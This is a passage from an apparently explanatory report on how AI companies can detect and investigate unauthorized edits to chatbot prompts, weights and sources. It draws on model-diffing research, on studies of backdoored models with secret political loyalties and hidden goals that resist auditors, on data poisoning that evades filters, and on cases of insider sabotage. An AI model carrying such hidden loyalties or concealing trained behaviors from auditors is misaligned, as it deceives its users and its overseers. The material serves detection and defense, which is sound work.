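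Repeatable outputs have since become much faster to produce. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that many fast routines already give the same result for any batch size, and that outputs vary because the software switches between routines as the batch changes. Fixing the few values that control the switch let two large open models run with 4% to 17% more delay per token than normal, while the existing repeatable modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as normal. At that speed, a company could reasonably run its whole service this way. If it wanted to leave the live service alone, it could make repeatable comparisons on separate machines by keeping the size and shape of the batch fixed, as *BlockLock* (2026) proposes. These comparisons would test the approved files but not what users receive.

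A "deterministic" setting does not guarantee identical scores. In its tests of SGLang's deterministic mode, LMSYS reported that each prompt produced the same output every time. *Vosti* (2026) later varied more of the serving conditions, including how the software splits long inputs and reuses earlier computation, and found mismatched scores in that mode and in the equivalent mode of another program, vLLM. Before treating a mismatch as evidence of an edit, the company should run the unchanged system many times under different loads to see whether mismatches occur anyway.

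An insider who knows the test questions or accounts could use the approved prompt for those and the altered one for everyone else. A test question consisting only of the letter "x" is especially easy to recognize. To guard against this, the company can also rerun a random sample of real conversations on the trusted server with the approved prompt, as an auditor using Token-DiFR would.

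## Finding out what a change does to behavior

A mismatched hash or an alarm from an output test shows that something has changed, but staff still need to know what the change does. They can read the new text of an edited system prompt. Nobody can read altered weights that way, so an investigator of Edit C has to work out the edit's effect from the model's answers or its internal calculations. Even a prompt's effect isn't always obvious from its text, as Anthropic learned from its limit on message length.

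### Running a behavioral diff

A behavioral diff compares two versions' answers to the same inputs to find out how their behavior differs. Suppose a company discovers that some servers are running weights that don't match the approved copy. Investigators load both sets of weights on isolated machines with the same prompt and settings, then take these steps:

1. They choose the inputs before seeing any answers.
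2. They put every input to both versions.
3. They score each answer by fixed rules, such as whether it favors one party's tax plan, without knowing which version wrote it.
4. They test each type of score for a difference and correct for the number of tests.
5. They read the answers behind the largest differences and check their explanation on fresh inputs.

Without the correction in step 4, investigators who test 20 independent types of behavior, each at the 5% level, have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even when the versions are identical. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) recommends the Holm correction. Investigators sort the 20 p-values, compare the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stop at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

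Fixed scores cover only the behaviors somebody thought to measure. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, used a language model to look for unexpected differences between two models. They gave both models 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. For each prompt, the language model described how the two answers differed. Software grouped similar descriptions, and the language model summarized each group as a hypothesis, such as "version B uses more tables."

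A second language model, acting as a judge, then checked each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. For each pair of answers, it decided whether the behavior was stronger in the predicted version (J = 1), stronger in the other version (J = −1) or absent (J = 0). Two measures summarize the verdicts:

frequency = (number of pairs with J ≠ 0) / (number of pairs)

accuracy = (number of pairs with J = 1) / (number of pairs with J ≠ 0)

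The method found undocumented differences between two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A direct count confirmed that the newer release used tables more often, in 13.9% of its answers compared with 0.7% of the older one's. The judge's frequency for this hypothesis was 11.4%, which is reasonably close.

The most frequent difference may not be the most important. Kempf and colleagues also examined a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Its answers were obviously shorter, averaging 68 tokens against the original's 496. The hypothesis that it gave unethical or dangerous advice had 100% accuracy but a frequency of only 3.4%, or 17 of the 500 prompts. An investigator who read only the top of a list sorted by frequency could overlook this hypothesis.

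The method failed on a model trained to assume that its user was a woman. It detected shorter and less detailed answers, which were real side effects of the training, but missed the assumption because few of the prompts were suited to eliciting it.

### How many answers to collect

Suppose 2% of the approved version's answers favor one party, and investigators want to detect a rise to 5%. For two rates p₁ and p₂, the number of answers needed from each version is approximately

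n = (z₁ + z₂)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here z₁ is 1.96 for a 5% significance level and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.0671 / 0.0009, or about 585. A slightly different standard formula gives 588, so investigators should plan for about 590 answers per version. If the test is one of 20 and must meet Holm's strictest threshold of 0.0025, they need about 1,110 per version. The answers should come from different inputs, because 590 answers to one question would show only how the model handles that question.

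The first problem with rare behavior is seeing it at all. The formula for finding an affected test account works here too. If a behavior appears on one input in 1,000, the chance of seeing it at least once in n random inputs is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which first reaches 95% at n = 2,995. The number of inputs needed for a 95% chance is roughly three divided by the rate. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) gives a matching figure, that 100,000 samples provide a 95% chance of seeing a behavior with a rate of 0.003%.

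A single appearance of the behavior is weak evidence that the two versions differ. If they behave identically, each appearance is equally likely to come from either version, so five appearances in the suspect version and none in the approved one would fall just short of significance at the 5% level, while six and none would reach it. Investigators need about 7,900 random inputs per version to have an 80% chance of seeing six or more appearances.

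An investigator needs far fewer answers if the questions are well chosen. Suppose Edit A raises the share of answers that favor one party from 10% to 50%, but only on questions about taxes. An investigator who asks only about taxes needs about 20 answers from each version to detect the change, but it is hard to know in advance that taxes are the topic to ask about.

### Fixed questions, replayed traffic and generated probes

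The easiest source of inputs is a fixed set of questions. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a small, fixed set of questions that covers a product's main tasks and its past failures. Software reruns the set whenever the model, prompt template or retrieval system changes, and checks for problems such as weaker refusals or worse bias scores, without requiring the answers to match earlier ones word for word.

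Averages over the whole set can hide a local change. Suppose 50 of 5,000 questions are about taxes, and the share of slanted answers to those 50 rises from 10% to 50%. That adds 20 slanted answers, which raises the overall rate by only 0.4 percentage points. *CASPER* (2026) therefore compares slices, which are groups of related inputs. A slice is large enough to smooth out chance variation in single answers but small enough to show a local problem.

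Replayed user traffic covers subjects that the people who wrote a fixed test set did not foresee. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company's software takes a real conversation without identifying details, cuts it off after one of the user's messages, and has a candidate model write the next reply. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

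The researchers used the replies to predict how often each model would misbehave after release. For types of misbehavior whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's older test, a collection of difficult prompts, covers only forbidden content, such as sexual material. For those types, replay predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the older test. Models also showed awareness of being tested about as rarely in replay as in real use, so an altered model would be less likely to recognize the test and behave well.

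Predicted rates were rougher, generally within a factor of two to five. The worst error was for needlessly using web search as a calculator. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Over all 20 types, the predictions were no better on average than assuming no change from the previous model. Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the replay environment and the live service. Those errors should partly cancel in a behavioral diff, because both versions run in the same environment.

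If replay reuses stored search results, both versions will get the same sources and the comparison won't show Edit D's effect. Investigators have to run each version with its own live list of permitted sites. They should also check which users the traffic omits. OpenAI's study excluded business accounts and customers who use its models through their own software, so a replay with the same exclusions would miss an edit that affected only those groups.

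Outsiders can't replay private traffic, but Sheahan and Carroll found WildChat a usable substitute, even though its conversations date from 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on it for three recent OpenAI models were off by a factor of about three on average. For six types of misbehavior connected with tools and long tasks, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest.

A language model can also play the user. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) compared simulated customer-service conversations with real ones. Customers wrote 50 words or fewer in 89% of the real conversations, but simulated customers did so in only 22% of theirs. Quality scores for different versions of the service correlated fairly well between the two (0.74). Simulated conversations may therefore help compare versions, but investigators shouldn't use them to estimate how often real users see a problem.

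Generated probes are more useful for searching because a program can follow up on anything that looks odd. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The models were also trained not to disclose these behaviors. An AI investigator questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior.

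When the investigator used only ordinary chat, at least one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The success rate was highest, at 58.0%, when another model wrote many varied openings of texts for the suspect model to continue. This tool helped most with models trained on documents describing their behavior. The hardest group of models had been trained on example conversations and then trained more strongly against confessing. For that group, the success rate averaged 22.2% over all tools, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so current models would probably do better.

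### Errors by language-model judges

Judges based on language models make it practical to score thousands of answers, but they have biases. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 of them. When comparing two answers, a judge that gave consistent verdicts on repeated trials could still strongly favor one because of its position. Judges' rankings shifted by as many as 14 places from one benchmark to another, so a judge's good result on one kind of task doesn't reliably predict its result on another. All 21 showed almost no preference for longer answers, which had been an earlier concern.

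*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that swapping the order of two answers changed the verdicts of more accurate judges less often, but still changed some. Investigators should randomize the order, or show each pair in both orders and discard contradictory verdicts.

Wrong verdicts also distort measured rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds two error measures into its estimates: the share t of real cases that the judge catches and the share f of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. If the true rate is p, the judge will report

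q = t · p + f · (1 − p), so p = (q − f) / (t − f)

If a judge catches 90% of slanted answers and wrongly flags 2% of fair ones, it will flag 3.8% of answers when the true rate is 2%, and 6.4% when the true rate is 5%. These errors narrow the gap between the two rates and add noise, so investigators need about 1,080 answers per version instead of 590.

Investigators usually estimate t and f from answers that people have labeled, and the correction can mislead if those answers all come from one version. Suppose the altered model writes in a blunter style, which raises the judge's false-flag rate from 2% to 5%, while the true rate of slanted answers stays at 2%. The judge will flag 6.7% of answers, and a correction based on the old version will turn this into 5.3%. The investigators will conclude that slanted answers have more than doubled, although only the style has changed. Fiedler (2026),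 in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that sharing one correction between two models can even reverse the direction of the difference while making the result look very certain. People should therefore label a sample of answers from each version.

### Comparing the models' internals

Investigators with both sets of weights can exaggerate the difference between them. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, do this one token at a time. If M and N are the two models and u is a possible next token, the exaggerated model uses

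log p(u) = log p_M(u) + α · [log p_M(u) − log p_N(u)] − log Z

α sets the strength of the exaggeration, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For Edit C, M would be the suspect copy and N the approved one. If the fine-tuning raised a word's probability from 1% to 2%, the exaggerated model with α = 3 would raise it to about 14%, so an investigator would see the word much sooner.

Reichherzer and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which fine-tuning had made a failure rarer, and used the exaggerated model to estimate the true rate. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. The method estimated rates as low as one in 100,000 from about 1,000 labeled answers. But the tester has to specify the failure and supply prompts on which it can occur, so the method can only measure behaviors the tester already suspects.

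Other methods look for the subject of the fine-tuning without a prior guess. As a model processes text, each layer produces lists of numbers called activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 random texts, averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens, and translated these averages into related words. One model had been trained only on sequences of numbers, which had the odd side effect of making it fond of cats. The words recovered from it included "cat," "tiger" and "kitty," although the random texts were unrelated to cats.

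The researchers gave these results to an AI investigator, which could also ask both models five questions. It identified the general aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. The best investigator without the activation results did so for 39%, with 50 questions. For specific details, the success rates were 30% and 1%.

These models were unusually easy to investigate because their training data covered a single subject. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training examples weakened the traces considerably, and when there were as many unrelated texts as training examples, the investigators averaged no more than 2 out of 5. An insider could hide the traces the same way by mixing in ordinary text, though some models trained on such mixtures also learned the intended behavior less well.

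Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, handled such mixtures better by comparing the models' raw scores for every possible next token:

Δ(v) = (fine-tuned model's score for token v) − (original model's score for token v)

The software lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position in a set of ordinary texts, then finds which tokens appear on the most lists. About 1,000 texts and the first 30 positions of each are enough. The method outperformed activation differences at every mixture tested, including one with twice as much unrelated text as training data.

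The method also worked on a model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 odd beliefs and then to conceal them. One was that answers containing recipes earn higher scores if they include chocolate. A single pass found words related to at least a third of the beliefs, including "chocolate." The results depended on the choice of text, and a belief about color words in Spanish answers emerged only with Spanish or multilingual text. If an insider had fine-tuned a model to favor a politician, the politician's name might appear on such a list, but an investigator would still have to find out how the model treated that politician.

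### Broad bias and narrow loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne consider systematic political bias the least worrying way to subvert a model, because evaluators can find it by repeatedly asking about politically sensitive subjects. The arithmetic above supports them for Edit A, where 20 questions on the right subject may be enough. They add that people disagree about what counts as neutral. A behavioral diff largely avoids that dispute because it measures only whether the answers changed.

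Repeated questioning works because the bias appears nearly every time the subject comes up. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes secret loyalties as varying in the range of situations that activate them and the range of actions the model may take. A loyalty that rarely activates can go undetected through thousands of political questions, whether an executive ordered it or one engineer added it alone.

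Lamerton and Roger trained three Qwen models to favor one politician, a kind of loyalty that is hard to find. The models encouraged harmful acts in about 70% of test conversations where the user held extreme views that would benefit that politician if acted on. They did so in at most one of 40 similar conversations that didn't meet this condition, and at most one of 100 that involved a different politician. On ordinary conversations, their token probabilities barely differed from those of the original models.

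The researchers also trained three copies of the medium-sized model on mostly ordinary conversations, with examples of the loyalty (the poison) making up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the data. The copies showed the loyalty in 61.5%, 64.5% and 55.5% of suitable conversations, respectively, so diluting the poison did not remove the behavior. However, each copy saw poisoned examples about the same number of times in total, so the result does not show that fewer examples would have worked.

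Auditors then tried five techniques, including asking direct questions and starting a reply for the model to finish. They used 30 answers for each combination of technique, model and level of knowledge. The table gives the highest detection rate any technique achieved.

| What the auditors knew | Three main models | Three diluted models |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% |
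| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% |
| The condition that activates the loyalty | 0% | 0% |
| The politician, but not the condition | 17% | 3% |

With zero detections in 30 answers, the true detection rate could still be as high as about 10%, but every technique gave the same result on every model. An automated auditing program that held longer conversations also failed to tell the loyal models from the originals at the first three levels. Knowing the condition didn't help auditors who had to guess the politician.

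A search of the training data did better. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 100 random conversations from each diluted dataset by how concerning they were. Of the conversations given the highest rating, five of seven were poisoned in the 12.5% dataset, three of five in the 6.25% dataset and one of three in the 3.125% dataset. Finding even one poisoned conversation could start an investigation, but an insider who trains the copy elsewhere may leave no data on the company's machines. Attackers may also disguise the data. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model failed to filter out poisoned examples even though researchers had explained the attack to it.

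Lamerton and Roger did not test comparisons of internals, but they recommend that others try them on these models. The outcome is hard to predict. The loyalty concerns a single politician, which should help, but the models were deliberately kept close to the originals during training on ordinary text, which such comparisons usually use.

### The value of a trusted earlier version

An auditor who can't compare a suspect model with the original can easily mistake behavior the model already had for an added loyalty. When given both the politician and the condition, the auditing program drew out the loyal behavior in 40% to 50% of conversations with the three main models. But the smallest original model, which had no loyalty training, gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of conversations.

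Substituting other names is a partial check. With the five simpler techniques and full knowledge of the condition, the medium-sized model showed loyalty to the real politician in 18% of answers and to each of four substitutes in 4% to 8%. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* similarly argues that because a secret loyalty serves a specific actor, defenders can list likely beneficiaries and test for loyalty to each one.

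With 100 public figures, 50 possible conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, an auditor would need 100,000 conversations per version. Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search too expensive and suggest starting with the most likely candidates. A trusted version can shorten the list of candidates, because words that score higher in the suspect copy may point to a person or subject.

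The best reference is the approved copy of the same release, since the suspect model should be identical to it. An investigator who used last month's release instead would have to find the loyalty among many legitimate changes, such as the new tables in Gemini's answers. The reference must also predate the insider's work. If someone altered the weights before the company saved its trusted copy, both versions will have the same loyalty and comparing them won't reveal it. A company that keeps signed checkpoints from several stages of training can test earlier ones until the behavior disappears, which also narrows down when someone introduced it.

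## Monitoring privileged staff and investigating an alert

Comparing a model's earlier checkpoints can narrow down when someone altered it, but to identify that person, investigators need records of what staff did on the company's systems. Banerjee and Aarne recommend insider-threat programs, which collect and review such records, as part of securing AI infrastructure. Most of the evidence on how to run these programs comes from older cases in other industries.

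### What is known about saboteurs

Much of this research comes from the CERT program at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005), a joint project with the US Secret Service, examined 49 incidents from 1996 to 2002. In each one, the insider mainly aimed to harm an organization or a particular person.

| Question | Finding |
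|---|---|
| What job did the insider have? | 86% technical, including 38% system administrators and 21% programmers |
| What set off the attack? | A specific event in 92% of cases, most often losing the job (47%), a dispute with the employer (20%) or a demotion or transfer (13%) |
| What was the motive? | At least partly revenge in 84% |
| Did the insider still work there? | 59% had already left |
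| Who noticed? | People outside the security staff in 71%, including customers in 24% |
| What identified the insider? | System logs in 70% |

Companies usually learned of the sabotage because data looked wrong or a system stopped working. They then used their logs to find out who was responsible. In many cases they could have detected the attack earlier if somebody had been reading the logs.

CERT's collection has since grown to more than 3,000 insider incidents of all kinds, including fraud and theft. *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) reports that malicious insiders often act within 90 days of leaving. It advises companies to review at least the previous 90 days of a person's activity when they resign. At a company where 100 engineers make 10,000 changes a year, that would mean checking about 25 changes per departure. Reviewers should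 also look for changes that have not yet taken effect, such as a feature flag set to switch on after the engineer's last day.

These samples contain only discovered cases. Keeney and colleagues found theirs through news reports, court records and Secret Service investigations, and warn that they may not be representative. An insider who quietly slanted a program's output is less likely to be in the data than one who crashed a server, because crashes attract attention. The study also left out insiders who mainly wanted money, which raises the share motivated by revenge. Someone who edits a prompt to promote a politician may have no grievance against the company, and by xAI's account, the employee it blamed in February 2025 had none.

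The studies also lack a comparison group of employees who did no harm. Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008), in *The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures*, examined 30 of the 49 cases more closely. All 30 insiders had some unmet expectation, such as a smaller bonus than they had hoped for, and 97% had already drawn attention for behavior such as lateness or conflicts with coworkers. But plenty of harmless employees are late or disappointed. If a company has 100 visibly unhappy engineers and one of them is a saboteur, a watch list of all 100 will include 99 innocent people.

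*Spotlight On* (Cappelli, Caron and colleagues, 2008) describes 15 cases, out of more than 200, in which insiders used programming techniques. These are the closest parallels to a prompt edit. In one, a manager at a state agency hid fraud for more than two years by disabling a single line of code that notified the security office whenever someone used a certain function. The researchers concluded that change controls might have exposed the changes in all 15 cases before the malicious code went live. Some of the organizations already logged changes to critical software, but either their tools allowed releases without a second person's approval or nobody checked the logs.

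Gardner and colleagues describe an even subtler edit at an investment bank. An employee altered a risk-assessment program so that the risks of deals rose in tiny steps, hoping traders wouldn't notice. Another programmer found the tampering by chance while trying to modify the code.

### The prosecution of Davis Lu

Davis Lu was a software developer at an Ohio company. Security Boulevard's *Developer Sentenced to Four Years for Sabotaging Employer’s Systems* (2025) identifies it as Eaton, a power-management firm. According to the US Department of Justice, Lu began sabotaging the company's systems after a 2018 reorganization reduced his responsibilities and access. By August 4, 2019, he had added code that crashed servers and stopped people from logging in. He also wrote code to delete coworkers' profiles, and a "kill switch" that would lock out every user if his name disappeared from the company's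 account directory.

On September 9, 2019, the company put Lu on leave and asked for his laptop. Security Affairs' *Former developer jailed after deploying kill-switch malware at Ohio firm* reports that the kill switch activated automatically and affected thousands of users worldwide. Lu had named it IsDLEnabledinAD, short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory." Prosecutors charged him in April 2021, according to The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025), and won a conviction in March 2025 after a six-day trial. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network* reports a sentence of four years in prison and three years of supervised release, and losses of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

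The case fits CERT's pattern of a technical employee who loses standing, prepares in advance and does the most damage around the time of departure. The damage was very easy to notice, but an insider at an AI company could use the same kind of condition in a way that is harder to notice, by writing code that adds a biased sentence to the prompt only after the insider's account is removed.

### Which access records help

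Suppose an insider makes Edit A, adding a sentence about tax plans to the live prompt. A useful record of that change would look something like this, with invented details:

| Part of the record | Example | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| Account and time | Engineer 17, 02:58 | Whose credentials made the change |
| Action and setting | Wrote to the live prompt | What the person did |
| Hashes before and after | 4e1b…c7, then a930…5f | Which exact text replaced which |
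| Device and network | Laptop 212, home connection | Whether the account's owner normally works this way |
| Login method | Password and hardware key | How hard the login would be to steal |
| Ticket and approval | None | Whether anyone authorized the change |

Records of who read a setting are useful too. An engineer who looked up the list of test accounts an hour before Edit B may have been preparing to avoid them, although the lookup could also have been routine.

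A record of a change is much less useful if several people share the account used to make it. In the cases that Keeney and colleagues studied, 15% of insiders used a group account, such as a common administrator login, and 13% used a company account. Each person should therefore log in with their own account. For an AI agent, the record should also include the instruction that led to the change and who gave it. CERT's findings on timing and motive are little help with agents, because agents don't resign or lose bonuses.

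Staff can detect some misuse only by combining records. Gardner and colleagues suggest comparing logins with door-badge records, which can reveal that someone at an office workstation is logged in as an employee who isn't in the building. They also suggest checking administrators' changes against help-desk tickets.

### Why most alerts are false

A company may also use software that scores each change for suspicious features, such as an unusual hour or a new device. Suppose staff make 10,000 changes a year, of which 2 are unauthorized. The detector catches 90% of unauthorized changes and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones. On average it will produce:

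- 2 × 0.90 = 1.8 real alerts
- 9,998 × 0.01 ≈ 100 false alarms

That makes about 102 alerts, of which about 2 are real. In general, if b is the share of changes that are unauthorized, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

P(real | alert) = b · d / (b · d + (1 − b) · f)

With these numbers, only 1.8% of alerts are real, or about one in 57. Improving the detection rate hardly helps, because even perfect detection would give only 2 real alerts among 102. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.018%.

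Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same argument about attacks on computer networks. In his example, a small office produces a million log entries a day, of which 20 come from intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged only one in 100,000 harmless entries, about a third of its alarms would still be false. Axelsson also noted that the best time to defeat a burglar alarm is during the day, when guards are used to false alarms. An insider could similarly make an edit on a busy release day.

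Matching each change to an approval reduces false alarms far more than tuning the detector would. A program looks up the hash of the new text or setting in the approval records and raises an alert only if it finds no match. Suppose 99.9% of 10,000 legitimate changes a year match. The ten that don't might be emergency changes awaiting review or changes whose approvals someone recorded incorrectly. With the 2 unauthorized changes, they produce 12 alerts a year, so one alert in six is real. Staff can investigate one alert a month thoroughly. They can use the detector's scores to decide which alerts to open first, but shouldn't use them to dismiss any, since the detector misses 10% of unauthorized changes.

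The program has to check that the content of the change matches what was approved. If it only checked for a ticket number, an insider could cite the ticket for somebody else's approved edit.

Matching fails when the approval is false. In one case Cappelli and colleagues describe, a programmer used the boss's computer and username to add two harmful lines to a product. The code began disrupting customers' communications five months after the programmer left. A simple precaution is to notify people of every change or approval made under their names, through a channel that someone using a stolen account can't easily intercept.

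### Objections about privacy and trust

Monitoring can easily go far beyond changes to a chatbot. Gardner and colleagues list chat messages, telephone logs, travel reports and corporate credit card records among possible sources, and suggest that chat and email may reveal worrying personality traits. Employees may reasonably object to an employer judging their personalities from private messages. They may also fear that managers will use the records for other purposes, such as finding out who spoke to a reporter.

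A company can answer much of this objection by monitoring settings instead of people. To match changes to approvals, it needs to know who changed the prompt, but it doesn't need to read that person's private messages. This approach fits the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, which requires organizations to collect personal data for a stated purpose and keep only what that purpose needs. Gardner and colleagues advise telling staff about the monitoring and consulting lawyers before it starts. The company can also require two people to approve any search of an individual's records, and log each search.

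This narrower monitoring would miss some evidence, such as a coworker's knowledge of an insider's plan. In 31% of the cases that Keeney and colleagues studied, someone else knew something about the insider's plans or activities. A confidential way to report concerns could bring in some of that information without anyone reading private messages.

Monitoring might also create the resentment it is supposed to detect. CERT's own work partly supports this objection, since Moore and colleagues list restrictions on online activity and violations of workplace privacy among the disappointments that preceded sabotage. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that administrators need to feel trusted, and recommend supporting staff as well as watching them. They cite a survey in which organizations whose staff felt better supported reported less misbehavior. The survey had only 23 responses, though, and a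 correlation can't show that the support caused the difference.

Good records also protect innocent employees. Without reliable logs, the coworkers whom Nickolas Sharp tried to blame for his data theft would have had little to defend themselves with. An alert is also less of an accusation if the company checks every change, including those made by executives.

### The order of an investigation

Staff who rush to fix a prompt after an alert may overwrite the edit before copying it and lose the best evidence of what happened. The steps below avoid this.

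1. **Save the served prompt and the logs.** Staff copy the complete text reaching the model, the live settings, the hashes of the loaded files and the access records to storage that nobody with access to the affected system can alter. They should prepare a script for this in advance, so that saving evidence doesn't prolong the harm.
2. **Compare the live files with the manifest.** A mismatch shows which part changed. If everything matches, investigators turn to what the manifest doesn't cover, such as settings in another company's console.
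3. **Restore the approved version.** Staff then repeat the questions that produced bad answers, and look for any scheduled program that could put the edit back.
4. **Find the kind of cause.** The alert may have come from an insider's edit, a bad update, an infrastructure fault or prompt injection by a user.
5. **Identify the account.** If someone edited the service, the access records should connect the change to an account, a device and a time.
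6. **Test whether someone stole the account.** Until investigators have done this, the company shouldn't accuse the account's owner.
7. **Tell those affected.** Users need to know what changed, when it started and ended, and which answers it may have altered.

The fourth step usually needs several pieces of evidence.

| Cause | Live files and manifest | Answers that go wrong | Useful test |
|---|---|---|---|
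| Insider edit | Usually a mismatch | Those that use the changed part | Ask the people named in the approval whether they gave it |
| Bad update | Match, if the company approved the update | Those from the new version | Put the previous version on one test server |
| Infrastructure fault | Often match | Those from certain servers or chips | Send the same request to several servers |
| Prompt injection | Match | Those in conversations that contain the planted text | Remove the text and ask again |

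An insider can imitate the other causes. A biased document planted in the company's own search collection will produce results that look like prompt injection, and a line hidden in a routine release will look like a bad update. Investigators who find one of these explanations should therefore still check who wrote the document or the line.

Lu's kill switch shows a danger in the fifth step, because disabling the identified account immediately could trigger hidden code. If possible, investigators should first search the live software for conditions that depend on the account, or replace the software with a trusted release. If the person is still making harmful changes, investigators may have to disable the account anyway and be ready to restore the service.

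The account in the log often belongs to someone other than the person who made the edit. Keeney and colleagues found that insiders used their own usernames in only 30% of cases. In 33% they used another person's username and password, and in 20% they used an unauthorized account they had created. For 92% of the accounts that insiders misused in these ways, companies had seen no suspicious activity beforehand. An account's clean history is therefore weak evidence that its owner made the edit.

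To check whether someone stole the login credentials, investigators ask the account's owner and compare the login with the owner's usual devices and locations, door-badge records and other activity at the time. Gardner and colleagues describe an employee who found that someone had logged in to her computer under her name a few hours earlier. Security staff traced the login to the laptop of a dismissed contractor, who had reached 24 user accounts through a shared account whose password the company had never changed. Device evidence can also mislead, as it could have when the programmer used the boss's computer.

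Detailed records also let a company inform its users more precisely. If it logged which prompt each account received, it can contact the 1% affected by Edit B and give them the inserted text; otherwise it can only warn everyone. After the May 2025 edit, xAI published neither the text nor an end time, so users couldn't judge which answers to distrust. If the company may want to prosecute, it should bring in a forensic specialist early, as Keeney and colleagues advise, so that the evidence remains usable.

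### Measuring the response with planted edits

Two measurements describe how well a company handles an unauthorized change. Time to detection runs from when the change goes live until a person or program identifies it as suspicious. Time to restoration runs from then until every user is back on the approved version. The sum of the two is how long users were exposed to the change.

Suppose a service gives 10 million answers a day, and a program checks the prompt every 15 minutes. The program will detect an edit after 7.5 minutes on average. If restoring the prompt takes another 30 minutes, the service will give about 260,000 answers with the altered prompt. If nobody notices the edit for three weeks, that number rises to 210 million, and restoring the prompt faster would barely reduce it.

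Real unauthorized edits are too rare to measure either time reliably, so a company can plant harmless ones in the live service. Each kind of edit needs its own drill:

- For Edit A, staff add a meaningless reference number to the prompt.
- For Edit B, they give a few test accounts an unapproved but harmless variant.
- For Edit C, they load weights with one insignificant value changed on a server that handles only test traffic.
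- For Edit D, they add an empty website they control to the list of permitted sources.

These drills test hashes and approval records. To test checks on the model's answers, staff need an edit that visibly changes those answers, such as an instruction to mention a fictional charity. They should confine the edit to test accounts.

The people who respond to alerts shouldn't know when a drill will happen. Gardner and colleagues similarly recommend testing backups by restoring a system from a randomly chosen past date that isn't revealed in advance, because a dishonest administrator who knew about the test could make sure it succeeded. Unannounced drills also test whether people do their jobs. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* attributes most failures to prevent, detect or limit insider incidents to human behavior.

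Suppose a company plants five edits in a week-long drill. Staff detect four, after 4 minutes, 9 minutes, 15 minutes and 6 hours, and haven't found the fifth by the end. The median time to detection is 15 minutes. An average of the four successes would leave out the worst result, so the company should report the missed edit separately. Even if staff catch all 12 edits planted in a year, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 22%. A real insider may also be harder to catch, because they may know the checks better than the people who plan the drills.

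Drills also give staff more reason to read alerts. In the earlier example, 2 of 12 yearly alerts were real. If the company plants 12 edits and all of them raise alerts, 14 of the 24 alerts will require a proper response, and staff can't tell in advance which are drills.

An insider whose edit is discovered might claim it was a drill. To prevent this, the planners can record a salted hash of each drill's exact text, target and end time in the tamper-evident log before the drill begins. Investigators can then check the edit against these entries, and if it matches none of them, it wasn't a drill.

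## Detecting changes ordered by senior leadership

A drill tests whether staff can catch a colleague who breaks the rules, but a chief executive may not need to break any. An executive who wants the company's chatbot to favor one party's tax plan can approve the change or alter the rules first.

### How authority weakens internal controls

If the chief executive asks for Edit A, every control can work as designed without stopping it. An engineer proposes the sentence, and a colleague who knows where the request came from approves it. The release program signs the new manifest and adds an entry to the log. The servers load the prompt because every hash and signature is valid, and the scheduled comparison shows a match. An output test may raise an alert, but staff who investigate will find an approved release and close the case.

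The executive can waive an independent review required by the company's rules, perhaps by calling the edit an emergency or telling an administrator to exempt the prompt. The executive can also replace a reviewer who objects. Suppose 20 employees may review prompts and each has an independent 80% chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 refuse is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, so an executive who can keep reassigning the review will almost certainly find someone who agrees. Later reviewers may also give in more easily if the first one lost a job. A company can prevent this kind of reassignment by making any refusal binding until a board committee, or another body the executive doesn't control, has ruled on it.

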